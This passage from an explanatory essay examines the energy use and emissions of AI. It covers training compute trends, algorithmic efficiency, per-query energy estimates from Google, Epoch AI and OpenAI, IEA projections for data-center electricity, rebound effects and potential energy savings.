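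Google's forecast was about total emissions from training, so a few giant models aren't enough to show whether it was right. Total emissions could fall even as the largest runs grew, if companies trained fewer models or moved to clean power.

Indirect evidence suggests training's total energy use is rising. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Even with chips becoming 40% more efficient annually, the electricity needed to run each year's new chips would grow by about 80%. These chips do both training and inference, so training's energy use would stay flat only if its share of the work shrank by more than 40% every year. In 2025, OpenAI still devoted about half of its computation to research and development.

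Spending has also grown. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. These figures include inference, so they are only a rough guide to training.

Google's forecast also covered only operational emissions. It left out emissions from manufacturing the hardware, which cleaner electricity for the data center doesn't reduce. Morand and colleagues estimate that manufacturing accounts for a median of 23% of a model's training footprint. Patterson and colleagues had themselves suggested that manufacturing was probably the bigger climate problem for information technology as a whole.

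The forecast could still come true in the about three years left in the decade, but the trend would have to change direction sharply. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI expect the largest training runs in 2030 to draw 4–16 gigawatts, at least 40 times the 100 megawatts that the largest runs recently passed.

### Does efficiency now drive progress?

That projection assumes that developers will keep needing much more computation. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, gives some reason to doubt it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, a fifth of Grok 4's estimated total, and some advanced the frontier. Kaplan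 adds that outside estimates of their computation have typically been too high.

Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning after the initial training on text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss after that first stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The old scaling curve therefore doesn't account for much of what now improves models.

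This is important evidence, and a reason to be wary of emissions figures based on guesses about a closed model's computation. But 10^26 operations is about 320 times what GPT-3 took. At Grok 4's energy efficiency, a run of that size would use about 62 gigawatt-hours. Even with GLaM's clean electricity, it would emit about 5,500 tons, ten times GPT-3's total. Many of the Claude models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and newer chips are more efficient. On the other hand, "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov argued that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded 10^26.

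Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured software progress across the industry. They placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability, then separated the gains due to extra training computation from the rest. According to Epoch AI's summary, they found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the model that used the least computation to reach each level, and estimates a yearly fall of 16- to 60-fold. An earlier study had found a yearly fall of about threefold for 2012–2023.

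If these figures are right, a sixfold gain from software and a fivefold increase in computation contribute about equally to progress at the frontier. That is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's account and with Epoch AI's own statement that the story is "dominated by scale". The software gain would have let a developer match the previous year's abilities with over 80% less computation, but the leading developers increased their computation instead.

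Software and scale are also hard to separate. Earlier work had put the total improvement from software between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold from small experiments and the published literature. Most of the remainder came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also notes. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) suggests that mixture-of-experts designs, the type GLaM uses, may behave the same way.

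Some of the most valuable efficiency gains barely show up in experiments that a student could afford, and they most benefit the companies already running the largest models. This complicates Green AI's hope of including undergraduates with laptops in AI research.

Finding efficiency gains also takes computation. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. If that is about right, doubling the computation available for experiments speeds progress by 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but the importance of computation in the model fits Kaplan's description of compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory's experiments can give it a large footprint even if training its final model uses little energy.

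### The critics of scale, and Schwartz's later work

Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker argued against making AI models ever larger in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024). They rejected the assumptions that better performance comes from scale and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They also warned that demand for computation was growing faster than performance, and that the cost was concentrating power in a few companies.

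Their first claim looks better after Anthropic's disclosure than it did in 2024, but it goes too far, since larger budgets have clearly helped too. Their complaint that computation grows faster than performance is true almost by definition when loss follows a power law, and it doesn't show that the performance wasn't worth having. Their strongest claim is that many tasks don't need the largest model.

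Roy Schwartz tested that last idea with Michael Hassid and colleagues at Meta in *The Larger the Better?* (2024). They compared small and large code-writing models on the same computing budget, for example one answer from a 70-billion-parameter model against five from a 13-billion-parameter model. When automatic tests could identify a correct program, the smaller models did better by up to 15%. Without such tests, the large model's single answer was better than the one selected from the small model's attempts.

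In *Don't Overthink It* (2025), Hassid, Schwartz and colleagues studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. For a given question, the shortest of several chains was up to 34.5% more accurate than the longest. A method that runs several chains at once and stops when the first one finishes matched or beat ordinary majority voting on small computing budgets, while generating up to 40% less text. Both papers address Green AI's original question of how much performance a given amount of computation yields, but they apply it to running models, where a saving recurs with every query.

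## How much energy do AI queries and data centers use now?

A typical text query to a chatbot used about 0.3 watt-hours in 2025, roughly what a television uses in ten seconds. The world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours that year, according to the International Energy Agency. Their electricity use grew by 17%, while the world's grew by 3%. Text queries account for very little of the data center total, so a low figure per query is weak evidence that AI's overall energy use is small.

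### From training to inference

A developer trains a model once, but inference uses additional electricity for every query. ChatGPT was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, according to the IEA report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). If each prompt uses 0.34 watt-hours, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, those prompts would use as much electricity in a day and a half as training GPT-3 did. They would take a year to use the estimated 310 gigawatt-hours that went into training Grok 4.

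Patterson and colleagues found that inference already used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 shifted public attention to it. Spencer and Singh write that the balance has now shifted "decisively" to inference. That can't be true of every developer, since OpenAI was still using about half of its computation for research and development in 2025.

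### Energy per text query

In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT query used about 3 watt-hours, which many people repeated as "ten times a Google search". He had to work from public information about hardware and model size. Global Footprint Network's *Digging Deeper* (2026) explains that the estimate assumed older A100 chips and a large dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every word. The estimate also didn't reflect how efficiently commercial services now batch queries.

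A chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each word, and fetching takes far more energy than arithmetic. Batching saves energy because a server that answers many users at once can fetch the parameters once for all of them. Differences in factors such as batching can make measurements of the same model disagree. Two benchmarks of one Llama model with 70 billion parameters measured about 1.7 and 0.28 watt-hours per prompt.

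Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) revised the estimate for a typical ChatGPT query to about 0.3 watt-hours. It assumed newer H100 chips, a model that activates about 100 billion parameters at a time, shorter answers and, as PC Gamer reported, servers drawing 70% of their peak power. Epoch AI warned that its figure was uncertain and that very long queries could use 2.5 to 40 watt-hours.

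Altman published a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an "average query" in June 2025, without explaining how OpenAI had calculated it. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, Mytton asked whether a query meant one exchange or a whole conversation. The number is nearly impossible to check on its own, but it is close to Epoch AI's estimate, and Microsoft researchers separately arrived at a median of 0.34 watt-hours for models with over 200 billion parameters. This agreement makes a few tenths of a watt-hour a credible figure for ordinary text queries in 2025.

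### Google's measurement

Google gave much more detail in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). David Patterson and Jeff Dean, who wrote the 2021 and 2022 papers on training, are among its authors. They and their colleagues measured the power of the machines serving the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. For the median text prompt in May 2025 they reported 0.24 watt-hours:

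| Component | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges in demand | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 |

Many benchmarks count only the first row. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only that row, and only their most efficient data centers, they got 0.10 watt-hours. Google's headline figure is therefore more complete than most, but it leaves out the user's own device, the network outside the data center and all training. Epoch AI includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and estimates that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours.

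To calculate its median, Google's team worked out the average energy per prompt for each model behind the Gemini app, ranked the models by that average, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The team chose a median because a small number of very demanding prompts would pull up a mean. A median is reasonable for describing a typical user, but anyone calculating Gemini's total energy use needs the mean. If 95% of prompts took 0.24 watt-hours and 5% took 10, for example, the median would be 0.24 while the mean would be about 0.73, three times as high.

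The method also affects Google's most striking claim, that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. But the median drops at once when a smaller model starts handling the middle prompt, even if no existing model has become more efficient. The claim also implies that the median prompt took about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well over twice the 3 watt-hours de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT a year earlier. His estimate is now badly out of date, but it was not absurd for its time.

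De Vries, who now publishes as de Vries-Gao, and Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use, both criticized Google's paper. PC Gamer reports that they objected that Google compared its median with their averages and left out images and video, which Gemini also produces. They also wanted emissions based on the electricity that actually supplies each data center. Google's figure of 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt takes into account its clean-energy purchases, which lowered the carbon intensity of its electricity in 2024 from 345 grams per kilowatt-hour to 94. Without that reduction, the figure would be about 0.09 grams per prompt.

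The last objection is that Google's water figure of 0.26 milliliters, or "five drops", covers cooling at the data center but leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. De Vries-Gao called the figure the "tip of the iceberg", according to Neowin's *Experts accuse Google of downplaying AI water use*.

All of these criticisms are fair, but 0.03 grams is still very small when tripled. The restriction to a median text prompt matters much more, because the paper gives no indication of Gemini's total energy use.

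### What the small figure leaves out

A billion prompts a day at 0.24 watt-hours each would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.02% of what data centers used in 2025. Spencer and Singh assume higher figures: ten billion queries a day, comparable to all the world's internet searches, at 1 watt-hour each. That would use 3.6 TWh a year, still under 1% of the total. Whether a text query takes 3 watt-hours or 0.3, which is disputed, therefore makes little difference to estimates of data centers' total electricity use.

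AI clearly uses far more than this. The IEA projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centers will more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. Spencer and Singh conclude that most of the planned capacity must be for other work, such as training, video, agents and business software. No company that has published a per-query figure has also published a breakdown of its energy use across these kinds of work.

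The IEA estimates that generating a high-resolution image can take ten times as much energy as a short text reply, and that video, reasoning and agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. A reasoning model uses about as much energy to generate each word of its intermediate steps as each word the user sees. Fortune (2025) reported that Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov's AI Energy Score project tested 40 open models and found that reasoning multiplied energy use by 30 on average.

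An agent calls a model repeatedly as it plans, uses tools and checks its work. Spencer and Singh's estimates range from 0.05 watt-hours for a text reply by a medium-sized model to 50 watt-hours for an agent that reasons through four to six calls. If 1% of a billion daily prompts were agent tasks of that kind, they would use twice as much energy as the other 99% combined.

The 50 watt-hour figure is a rough estimate. It includes only the energy used by graphics processors, and Spencer and Singh extrapolated it from tests of an open model that handled one query at a time. A commercial service with good batching would probably use less energy for the same task, but many agents now make far more than six calls. Agents can also work unattended, so the time people have to type and read no longer limits demand. Energy use also depends on the model, and Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that it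 varies by a factor of 300 between open-weight models for some tasks.

### Data centers after the flat decade

Eric Masanet and colleagues calculated in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020) that data centers' energy use rose by only 6% between 2010 and 2018, while the computing they did rose by 550%, so energy per unit of computing fell by more than 80%. This gave people who doubted the more alarming forecasts a strong precedent. But part of the saving came from moving work out of small, badly run server rooms into large cloud data centers, which companies can do only once.

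Data centers' electricity use, once flat, is now growing. The IEA estimates that they used about 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, and that use by AI-focused data centers grew 50% in 2025. Its central projection for 2030 is 950 TWh, which implies growth of about 14% a year. AI-focused data centers account for around two-thirds of the projected increase.

The IEA bases its projections on the number of servers that manufacturers ship, which is more reliable than multiplying a guessed number of queries by a guessed energy use per query, or adding up announced projects. In Texas, requests from data centers and other large users to connect to the grid reached 230 gigawatts in January 2026, nearly three times the state's record peak demand, and developers will never build many of the projects behind those requests.

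Supply shortages also limit growth in the next few years. Spencer and Singh cite analysts who expect specialized memory production to support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027, while gas turbines take around five years to arrive. These shortages are one reason the IEA kept its projection for 2030 almost unchanged despite booming investment. In November 2026 it gave a slightly higher figure of roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA considers the outlook after 2030 much less certain.

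These numbers are small next to the world's total. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts world electricity use at 28,600 TWh in 2025, so data centers used about 1.7%. They are projected to use around 3% by 2030 and to account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in demand until then. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tons in 2035, about 2% of emissions from electricity generation and a smaller share of all emissions. These figures cover all data centers, including those that stream films and store photographs.

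Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, but where they cluster, they account for as much as 20–30% of a state's or metropolitan area's demand.

### The companies' own totals

The data centers of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used about 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. Google's data centers used 30.8 TWh in 2024, more than double the 14.4 TWh they used in 2020, according to its 2025 environmental report. Microsoft's 2025 sustainability report shows that the company's energy use was 168% above its 2020 level and its emissions were 23% above. Microsoft's emissions have risen even though it has promised to be carbon negative by 2030.

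Google reported that its data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024, while their net emissions from electricity fell. Elsworth and colleagues call this an "important decoupling", but most of it came from clean-energy purchases. Excluding those purchases, the carbon intensity of Google's electricity fell by only 6%, which implies that gross emissions rose by about a fifth.

Technology companies' renewable power purchases deserve credit to the extent that they lead to clean power plants that would not otherwise be built. These companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, so their money probably does fund some new construction. But the IEA expects data centers to have 15–27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired generation by 2030, mostly in the United States, and those plants will produce emissions even if the companies buy wind power elsewhere.

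### Did efficiency cause the growth?

Many critics of AI's energy use argue that efficiency gains will not reduce it, because people use more computing when it becomes cheaper. Luccioni, Strubell and Kate Crawford made this case in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), and Dustin Wright and colleagues made a related argument in *Efficiency is Not Enough* (2023). Spencer and Singh describe efficiency gains as "fuelling broader adoption" and call this the Jevons paradox.

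Suppose a service uses 100 units of energy and an improvement halves the energy per task. The service would use 50 units for the same number of tasks. If the lower cost leads people to run 60% more tasks, it would use 80 units, and the rebound effect would cancel 60% of the expected saving. Total energy use would rise only if the number of tasks more than doubled, an outcome known as Jevons' paradox.

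AI's energy use per task has fallen while its total energy use has grown, as the paradox predicts, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Models became more capable, so people found new uses for them. Companies added AI to search engines and office software whether or not users had asked for it. Investors financed data centers to meet demand they expected. The paradox is also not inevitable, since computing grew more than sixfold from 2010 to 2018 while energy use barely changed.

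The IEA reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year and that the number of active users roughly tripled over the past year. If each user had kept making the same requests, energy use would have dropped by about 70%. Instead, it rose by 50% in AI-focused data centers, to five times the level that calculation predicts. The difference must come from heavier use per person, business customers and training. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from lower costs and how much from better models.

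Electricity prices are unlikely to be the main mechanism. Spencer and Singh estimate that an advanced AI data center costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, including its computers. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running that kilowatt nonstop for five years costs about $3,500, so a lower power bill barely changes the price of AI. Getting more answers from the same chip does lower the price, and most efficiency gains also make that possible.

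That suggests a stronger version of the rebound argument, which would hold only until chip supply caught up with demand. If companies can use every chip they can buy, any chips freed by a more efficient model immediately go to other work. Total electricity use then depends on how many chips manufacturers deliver, and efficiency determines how much work those chips do.

To show that efficiency caused the growth, researchers would need to measure how use changes when only the cost of AI falls. A provider could cut the price of an unchanged model for some randomly chosen customers and compare their use with other customers' use. Researchers would also need to know whether the extra queries replaced other computing, and whether they used more energy than the efficiency gain saved. AI companies have the records for such a study but little reason to publish them.

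### Savings elsewhere

Defenders of AI reply that its share of emissions is small and that it could save more energy than it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as optimizing industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) a year by 2035. That is 3% of the energy the world's consumers use and nearly four times what all data centers are projected to use in 2030.

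This is an estimate of potential savings, and achieving them depends on companies overcoming barriers such as poor data and a lack of digital skills. Many of the savings also come from specialized software that monitors a factory or a power grid. This software may need much less computing than chatbots and video generators do, and the energy it saves doesn't depend on anyone building larger language models.

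AI could also raise energy use outside data centers by speeding up economic growth. The IEA estimates that this could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%. A 1% rise would cancel about a third of the potential saving, and a rise of 3% or more would cancel roughly all of it.
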